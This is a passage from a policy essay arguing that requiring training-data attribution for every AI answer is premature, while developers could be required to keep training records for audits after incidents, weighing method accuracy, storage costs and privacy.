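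The main argument for waiting is that nobody knows how accurate attribution is on a large commercial model. The methods efficient enough to search a large training set scored poorly in retraining tests, even on small models. Methods that their inventors present as useful for governance have often had little testing. Berdoz and colleagues presented theirs at a workshop on AI governance, but checked it against full retraining on only four generated texts. In a test on Wikipedia text where each method could pick only one passage, keyword search found a more influential one than their method did.

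A harmless-looking list could also falsely reassure a regulator. If the method searched only a thousandth of the data, the important texts may be in the rest, or they may be on the list but look innocent, as in subliminal learning. And if different methods rank the texts differently, a company that can choose the method can report the most convenient ranking.

Running attribution on every output would also be expensive, but keeping the records is far cheaper. At about four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens of text take up 40 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, 100 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up another 200 terabytes. Pictures, video or the extra data needed to resume training would take more space, but storage would still be a small part of the cost of building such a model.

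Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping everything. The passage that most influenced a medical answer could be someone's forum post about their own illness, and an attribution report would show it to an auditor. A duty to keep all training data could also conflict with the right to erasure under EU law, or with settlements like Anthropic's, which required the company to destroy pirated books. A retention law would need exceptions, and might let developers keep only a hash and a description of any data they had to delete.

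Requiring attribution for every answer would be premature on this evidence, but there is a good case for requiring developers to keep the records needed for it. A regulator could then order an analysis after a serious incident, when the cost is easier to justify and researchers have a specific behaviour to test. The report on that analysis should state which method the researchers used, how much of the data they searched, and whether retraining at least a smaller model without the top-ranked texts confirmed the result.
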